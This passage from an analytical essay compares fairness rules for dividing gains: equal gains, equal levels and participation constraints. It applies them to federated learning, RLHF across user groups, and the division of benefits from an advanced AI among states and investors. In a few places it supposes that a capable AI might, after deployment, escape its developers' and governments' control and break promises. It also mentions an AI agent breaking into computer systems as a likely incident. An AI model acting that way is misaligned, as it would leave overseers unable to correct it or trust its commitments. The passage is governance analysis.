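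| One model, weighted by amount of data | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| One model, equal levels | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| One model, constrained equal levels | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| One model, equal gains | 1.94 | 0.34 |
| A different mixture for each holder | 0.99 | 0.34 |

Equal levels nearly triples the large holder's error, so it leaves. Equal gains keeps it in but does little for the small holders. No shared estimate can reduce the large holder's error by more than about 0.06, so under equal gains the small holders can't improve by more than that either, although they could improve by 0.5 without the large holder. They do better under the constrained rule, but they would still do slightly better by leaving together. No single weighted average keeps all three, because if the large holder's error is at most 0.40, neither small holder can get below about 1.53, and the two can get 1.50 on their own.

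The method in the last row avoids the conflict by giving each holder its own mixture of everyone's estimates. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that no holder can then do better in a smaller group, because it can always give zero weight to the holders outside that group. If each holder can only blend the shared model with its own, no holder wants to leave alone, but several may want to leave together. In one of their examples, three small holders have errors of 0.280 when grouped with a large holder and 0.278 without it.

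### Training for participation

Later researchers tested participation on neural networks. The workshop paper *To Federate or Not to Federate* (Cho, 2022) introduced IncFL, a method that increased the number of data holders with a reason to join by 30–55%. *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuller version called MaxFL, which is designed to maximize the number of holders for whom the shared model beats a threshold. In the experiments, each holder's threshold was the error of a model it had briefly trained alone.

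MaxFL gives most weight to holders close to their thresholds and almost none to those who are already well satisfied, or to those so far from satisfied that helping them might drive others away. An equal-levels objective would concentrate on the worst-served holders, even if they were unlikely to stay.

In one experiment, 100 holders trained a model to recognize clothing and could leave or return freely after the tenth of 200 rounds. At the end, MaxFL satisfied 37% of them, and its shared model had an average accuracy of 71%. Ordinary averaging satisfied 4%, with an average accuracy of 44%. A fairness method that gives more weight to holders with large errors satisfied none, with an average accuracy of 30%.

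These figures overstate what the holders gained. In another test, new holders could use either the shared model or their own, whichever met their needs. Their average accuracy was 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with ordinary averaging. Their own models were already so accurate that cooperation added little.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each data holder tells the server the lowest accuracy it would accept and how its accuracy would vary with its weight in the average. The server then chooses weights to minimize the shortfalls below these thresholds. On three image datasets, 51–54% of holders took part, while ordinary averaging never kept more than 12%. Part of the difference came from poor early models that drove holders away. When the researchers made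 everyone take part for the first five rounds, ordinary averaging reached 48% accuracy on one dataset instead of 17%, though the new method reached 67%.

In this experiment, a holder compares the shared model with its current model, which it may have developed from an earlier shared one. A holder that leaves keeps what it has learned, so cooperation can improve its fallback. The method assumes that holders report their thresholds truthfully, although a holder might get more weight by exaggerating.

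Both methods put the participation constraint into the training objective, but neither equalizes gains. Once a holder is safely above its threshold, further improvement for that holder adds little or nothing to the objective. So designers don't need an equal-gains rule even if their main worry is that holders will leave.

### A weaker promise to groups

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the core to federated learning because holders can leave together. A holder's utility is how far its error is below the worst it could have. A group of s holders out of n can block a shared model only if leaving would give each member at least n/s times its present utility, and at least one member more than that, so a smaller group needs a larger proportional gain.

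With this discount, they prove that a stable model exists under fairly general conditions. They look for a model θ that maximizes the sum of the holders' utilities, each divided by that holder's utility under θ. At θ, every ratio is 1, so the sum over all n holders is n. If s holders could block θ with another model, each of their ratios under that model would be at least n/s, and at least one would be larger. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts θ maximizing the sum.

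The discount makes the guarantee much weaker than the ordinary core's. A single holder among ten is guaranteed only a tenth of the utility it could get from its favourite model, so it may still have good reason to leave.

Chaudhury and colleagues argue that their condition protects holders from a partner with bad data. Suppose one model gives three holders errors of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives them 10, 10 and 900. Minimizing the worst error selects the second model, which cuts the third holder's error by a tenth but makes the others' errors ten times as large. The first two would gain by leaving together, but their ability to block the second model under the discounted condition depends on their worst possible error. If that is 20, leaving raises their utility from 10 to 19, more than the required factor of 1.5. If it is 100, leaving raises their utility only from 90 to 99, so they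 cannot block the second model.

### One language model for two groups

Developers of language models face a similar choice when their users disagree. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually while keeping it close to a *reference model*, the version they started from.

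If developers fit one reward model to everyone's ratings, a majority can outweigh a minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead maximizes the reward of the worst-served group, which is an equal-levels objective. In a small experiment, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted brevity, and the trained model achieved both. But an answer can easily be both positive and short, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

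Suppose the developers have a reference model and three candidates to replace it:

| Model | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Gains over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.30 | – |
| P | 0.60 | 0.60 | (−0.20, 0.30) |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.50 | (0.05, 0.20) |
| R | 0.90 | 0.40 | (0.10, 0.10) |

Equal levels picks P, which leaves group 1 worse off than before. The constrained rule picks Q because Q's lowest score is the highest among the models that make neither group worse off. Equal gains picks R. Keeping a model close to its reference doesn't guarantee that every group does at least as well as before, so developers who want to exclude P have to add that requirement and then choose between Q and R.

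### What the scores can be compared on

That choice depends on whether a score of 0.5 means the same for both groups. In the standard method, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, so adding 0.5 to all of group 2's scores would fit its ratings equally well. P, Q and R would then score (0.60, 1.10), (0.85, 1.00) and (0.90, 0.90), and both equal levels and the constrained rule would pick R. Equal gains picks R either way, because the added constant cancels out when gains are calculated. This support for equal gains comes from how developers measure preferences, not from anyone's right to refuse.

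The size of the units is also uncertain. A group whose members often disagree may have smaller score differences than one whose members agree, even if the answers matter just as much to both groups. If group 2's differences were 40% as large, the gains would be (0.05, 0.08) from Q and (0.10, 0.04) from R. Q would then be the choice under equal gains.

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule don't need a common unit, but Q and R tie under both. They tie under Nash's rule because the product of the gains is 0.01 for each model. They tie under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if Q, R and the reference are the only options, because each model then gives one group its largest possible gain and the other group half of its largest.

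Suppose the developers could answer with Q half the time and R the other half. The average gains would be (0.075, 0.15), with a product of 0.01125, and each group would get three quarters of its largest gain. Both rules therefore prefer the mixture to either model alone. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proves that no planner who follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, can rank outcomes so that the ranking always yields either rule's choices. Such a planner who considers Q and R equally good should consider a coin toss between them no better.

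The result gives no advantage to equal gains. The proof uses only symmetry and efficiency, so it also applies to equal gains and the constrained rule. One can also reject the axiom here, since tossing a coin may be fairer than choosing one group's favourite.

Peitler and Schlag prefer to divide each party's gain by the largest gain that party could have, then add up the results. This satisfies the axioms but gives Q, R and the mixture the same total, 1.5. Adding a model S that scored (1.00, 0.30) would break the tie, because group 1's largest possible gain would double to 0.20 and the totals would become 1.25 for Q and 1 for R. Developers could therefore influence the choice between Q and R by training a model they never release.

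Rescaling can be more complicated than multiplying every score by the same number. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, point out that reward models fitted to comparisons may stretch some parts of a scale more than others. In their example, two parties choose a point between 0 and 1, and each wants it as close as possible to its own end. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both choose the midpoint. Squaring the first party's costs doesn't change its ranking of the points, but it moves the rules' choices to about 0.60 and 0.62, closer to the second party's end.

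Gupta and colleagues propose a procedure that uses only the direction in which each party wants to move and the distance to its favourite option. Such distortions don't affect it, but it requires a definition of distance between two language models. The procedure also doesn't use the parties' fallbacks, so it doesn't guarantee that each party will do at least as well as it would by refusing.

### Who can keep the old model?

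A reference model is a group's fallback only if the group could really go on using it. A developer can withdraw the old model when it releases a new one, and group 1 may then have to choose between the new model and a competitor's. On the other hand, if group 1 can run a good freely available model on its own computers, its fallback may be better than the reference model. The choice changes accordingly, even if group 2's fallback stays at 0.30:

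| Group 1's real fallback | Models it would accept | Constrained equal levels | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | P, Q, R | P | Q |
| 0.80 | Q, R | Q | R |
| 0.87 | R | R | R |

A guarantee based on the reference model would protect group 1 too much in the first case and too little in the last. If group 1 could get only 0.55 elsewhere, it would use P even if it preferred the old model. It might still have a fair complaint, for example if the developer had promised to keep the old model running, but that complaint would be based on the promise rather than on the group's ability to leave.

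Developers who can tell the groups apart may not have to choose between R and P. They could give R to group 1 and P to group 2, for scores of (0.90, 0.60), much as Donahue and Kleinberg avoid conflict by giving each data holder its own mixture. This would work well for differences in taste, such as how long answers should be, but not if group 1 objected to the answers group 2 received.

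## Whether an AI needs the consent of the powerful

People who dislike one language model can usually switch to another. If a single advanced AI managed much of the world's economy or defence, everyone would be subject to its decisions, including people who had never agreed to it. Suppose such an AI has to divide benefits among many parties, some of whom could have stopped the project. Does it have to equalize their gains?

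### Who can stop the project, and when

An advanced AI needs money, chips, electricity, skilled staff and legal permission, so investors, suppliers, developers and governments can each delay or block its deployment. Some will accept the promise of a modest share of the gains. An investor who could turn 10 units into 12 elsewhere has reason to back a project with a one-in-five chance of success if it promises 60 units on success, because the expected return is also 12. If success would be worth 1,000 units, 940 remain for everyone else.

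A rival government can block a project it has no part in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state came close to complete dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and bomb the data centres if that failed. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Moving the data centres underground would be slow and very expensive, and hackers or insiders could still get in.

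This power to block may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. After deployment, a sufficiently capable system might not need its investors, its developers or any government. The argument's first premise, that an agreement needs every party's consent, would then be true only before deployment, at least as a claim about power.

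A can foresee this, so it will ask how likely the AI is to keep any promise made to it. This is a version of the commitment problem that arises when power shifts, except that A may lose its bargaining power altogether. Suppose A has 60 units without the project and would end up with nothing if the AI broke its promise. If A thinks the promise will hold with probability q, and cares only about its expected level, it signs when

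q × promised level ≥ 60

A promise of 500 units is enough if q is at least 12%, but a promise of exactly 60 is enough only if A is certain the AI will keep it.

Someone who favours equal levels might promise A whatever it asks, planning to let the AI equalize levels once nobody can stop it. But A will consider this possibility too, and will ask for more or refuse. If the AI does keep the promise after deployment, the reason is that A gave up its veto in return for it, since A no longer has the power to refuse.

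A guarantee would be safer if the parties kept some power after deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. A joint off-switch would keep the participation constraint in force for as long as the switch worked. But each party could also keep threatening to use it, so designers would have to choose between protecting A from a broken promise and protecting everyone else from A's threats.

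### Removing the motive to fight

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an advanced AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. One of his rules for the programmers was "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", where the "initial dynamic" is the process that the AI starts from. Another rule was that the programmers should not give themselves a larger vote than anyone else.

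Yudkowsky imagines an objector called Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky replies by asking other people what an AI's programmers should do about such claims, after deleting each adviser's own name from the advice. Even selfish advisers would then tell the programmers to ignore Dennis. Yudkowsky also imagines terrorists who are building an AI and ask what they would advise an enemy building one to do. They couldn't persuade the enemy to consult only members of the terrorists' religion, so they would advise consulting everyone, and Yudkowsky thinks they should follow the same advice.

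This argument resembles Cohen's demand that the rich justify their terms to the poor. It shows that Dennis can't justify his claim to others, but not that he will cooperate. A party that could take most of the benefits by acting alone may admit that no general principle favours it and still act alone. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether AI projects not run by people like Dennis would have anything to fight over. Including everyone therefore reassures people who fear exclusion, but may not satisfy someone who expects to win. An equal say doesn't guarantee equal levels either, since people might choose an unequal result.

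Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before launch. He has doubts about giving people in the present a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800, shown the country in 2000, would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some by the end of slavery. A veto before deployment can protect people from an AI that has misunderstood them, but it can also let slaveholders keep their power.

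The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) and recommends a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggests that companies could promise early on to share any profits above a very high threshold. The promise would cost a company little because it would probably never make such profits. This works best while nobody knows who will be ahead, because once A is close to success, making the same promise would mean giving up a great deal.

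### One AI with two owners

Two nations might also share an AI to avoid a race. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) warn that if nations can't agree on how a joint system should behave, each may rush to build its own, leaving less time to make it safe. A policy is a plan for what the AI will do after each possible observation. Critch and Russell ask what a policy must look like if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other.

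If the owners have the same beliefs, then by a theorem of Harsanyi's the AI maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can fail both owners when their beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

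If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each is 90% sure of getting the cake and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. In general, the AI should multiply each owner's initial weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

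Such bets can make equal levels acceptable to someone who would otherwise refuse them. Suppose Alice could get 24 with a robot of her own and Bob could get nothing. Alice would refuse an even split, which gives her 20, but she would accept the bet, which gives both of them an expected 27. Equal gains would give Alice about 29.7 and Bob about 5.7, a gain of 5.7 each. Alice would be only 2.7 better off than under the bet, and Bob would be 21.3 worse off.

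The bet satisfies the participation constraint only before anyone sees the cake. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would like to cancel. Critch and Russell recognize this problem and say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets have been settled. A nation that had guessed wrong about an AI's effects might have far more at stake than Bob does.

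Their theorem supports neither equal gains nor equal levels, because it leaves the initial weights open. If Alice's weight is high enough, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour, and any policy that is better for Bob is worse for her. A follow-up by Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, assumes the owners will bargain over how much the machine prioritizes each of them. Neither paper accounts for what an owner could get by refusing.

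### When there are 1,000 units to share

Suppose AI would raise the total for A and B to 1,000 units, and B would still have 10 without an agreement. The result then depends on whether A could use AI to do well alone:

| A's fallback | Equal levels | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (500, 500) | (525, 475) | (500, 500) |
| 600 | (500, 500), A refuses | (795, 205) | (600, 400) |

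The first row is the earlier 1,000-unit case, where A's right to refuse gives no reason to prefer equal gains. In the second row, that right rules out equal levels, but A would still accept (600, 400) if it trusted the promise completely. If A thought there was a 10% chance of ending up with nothing, it would need a promise of 667, leaving B with 333. Equal gains would offer A 795, which it would accept if it thought the promise had at least a 75.5% chance of holding.

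The engineer Eric Drexler expects something closer to the first row. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argues that if AI can increase the total enormously, each party has more to gain from securing a share than from fighting for a larger one. The strength of this argument depends on how A values very large amounts. Suppose A can either accept a certain 500 units or try to take 990, leaving B with 10, and would fall back to 60 if it failed. With a 58% chance of success, the attempt would give A an expected level of about 600. If A values every unit equally, it would make the attempt, since it needs only a chance above 47%. If A instead values each doubling of its level equally, it needs a chance above about 76%, so it would take the 500.

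With more parties, the total has to grow more, because equal levels satisfies everyone only if the average share is at least as large as the most any party could have by refusing. A person who now has a thousand times the average wealth, and could keep it by refusing, would lose money from an equal division unless AI made the world at least a thousand times richer. Some very rich people might not mind, since the loss would hardly affect how well they lived.

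Growth doesn't help if A cares about power over others. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states seek to preserve their relative power, and that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. With fallbacks of 60 and 10, A has about 86% of the two parties' combined wealth, but at (525, 475) it would have 52.5%. If A cared only about its share, it would therefore refuse equal gains as well as equal levels, even though equal gains would increase its wealth almost ninefold. The two shares always add up to 100%, so if both parties cared only about their shares, they would have no surplus to divide.

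On this view, the risk of sabotage might lead A to accept equality. If A judges its options by expected units, and sabotage would reduce its chance of success from 58% to 47%, A would do slightly better to accept 500. But this protects B only if B can carry out sabotage or has an ally who can. The same power would also let B demand more than 500.

Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a deal. If A thinks it could get 600 alone and B thinks it could get 500, their expected fallbacks add up to 1,100, and no division of 1,000 units satisfies both. They can't easily settle this with a bet like Alice and Bob's, because if they cooperate, nobody will find out who would have won the race.

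### What the United States and China ask for

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks about advanced AI. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The terms made public so far concern shared dangers more than shared benefits.

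VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. The experts VOA interviewed expected the two governments to discuss incident warnings, but not technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

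By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

A warning about an escaped AI agent could help both countries without reducing the American lead, so both can support it whatever they think about equality. Like the Paris Agreement, the deal satisfies the participation constraint mainly because it requires so little. It can't show which division of AI's benefits the two countries would accept, since neither has offered the other a share.

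The AI talks were part of a larger package, however. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the countries also agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and were still discussing American concerns about rare earth shortages. Negotiators can therefore compensate a country that gains little from one part of a deal. Although the tariff cuts would cover goods of equal value, one side may gain much more from them than the other.

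Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a more ambitious agreement later. They suggest that once economic growth has eased tensions, several countries could supervise the slow development of superintelligence, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They don't propose a rule for dividing the benefits, and the standoff they describe would give the most influence to states that could sabotage the project.

### Simulated consent

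If imposing an AI on people without their consent is wrong whether or not they could stop it, then everyone's consent matters equally. But no developer can negotiate with eight billion people. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI estimate what the affected parties would agree to. It could follow a rule when the stakes are low or the situation is familiar, and simulate the negotiation in harder cases.

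Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit as leaving each person better off than their best outside option would. They use Nash's product of gains, measured from a non-cooperative baseline, as one way to make this precise. For A and B, with fallbacks of 60 and 10 and free transfers, maximizing the product again gives the equal-gains division, (525, 475). Levine and colleagues add that much of their proposal would also work with other accounts of a good agreement.

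Mutual benefit by definition requires that nobody loses, so the designers have to exclude arrangements in which anyone does before comparing products. Maximizing the product alone doesn't ensure this, because two losses multiply to give a positive number. Changes of +10, −5 and −5 have a product of 250, while gains of 5 for each of three people have a product of only 125, so an AI that only maximized the product might choose the first arrangement.

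Levine and colleagues tested whether instructions could make language models reason this way. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a common rule, such as the rule against opening a colleague's protected file without permission. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to simulate a negotiation got almost all the answers right but produced the most text. Models told to follow rules used less text and often failed when breaking the rule would have helped everyone. Models allowed to choose between these methods had results in between.

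The researchers decided which answers were correct themselves, so the test measures agreement with their judgment. It also gives little information about dividing benefits, because a colleague who would be glad that someone opened the file doesn't have to bargain over who gains more. A test of equal gains would need cases like A and B's, where everyone could benefit but each possible agreement favours someone.

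Simulated bargaining represents people even if they have no power to block the AI. But if the AI measures gains from what people would get without cooperation, it also copies their weak bargaining positions. A person who would starve without an agreement could gain from one that gives them very little, as Sen said of workers who accept terrible wages. And a simulated person can't walk out if the AI has misunderstood what the real one wants.

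### People without a veto

An AI project affects many people whose consent it doesn't need, including citizens of small countries, workers it might replace and people not yet born. Suppose that A and a third party, C, can block the project but B, like these people, cannot. A's fallback is 60, C's is 30 and B's is 10, and AI would raise the total to 1,000. Guaranteeing A and C their fallbacks, as voluntary participation requires, takes 90 units and leaves open how the other 910 are divided.

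| Division | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C share the gains equally, B stays at 10 | 510 | 480 | 10 |
| All three gain equally | 360 | 330 | 310 |
| All three end at equal levels | 333⅓ | 333⅓ | 333⅓ |

A and C would be far above their fallbacks in every row, so the need for their consent doesn't settle whether to include B. Being included in the division is worth 300 units to B, while the choice between equal gains and equal levels is worth only about 23.

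B may not even keep its 10 units. If A and C can go ahead without B, B's fallback is what it would have if they did. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI can do nearly all kinds of work, the owners of data centres could capture most of the gains. Suppose this would reduce B from 10 units to 4. A promise that nobody will fall below their fallback would then allow B to end up poorer than it is today.

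One remedy is to give B something that others need. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could give every citizen a key to a portion of its computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease to others. They compare this control to workers' power to withhold their labour, and think it would last longer than payments that a government could later stop. If B could lease its portion for 100 units, its fallback would rise to 100. But someone with power would have to hand out the keys, and B can't force them to do so by refusing to take part.

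Yudkowsky's proposal includes people like B from the start. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, says the AI would consult the extrapolated wishes of currently existing humans, whether or not they could have stopped it. Future people would count only through existing people's concern for them.

A could still make B's exclusion a condition of signing. It would have to claim to prefer its fallback of 60 units to the 360 it would get if all three gained equally, and C could doubt that A meant it. If A did mean it, the project's organizers might have to give in to get A's signature, but they could not tell B that A's right to refuse made the exclusion fair.
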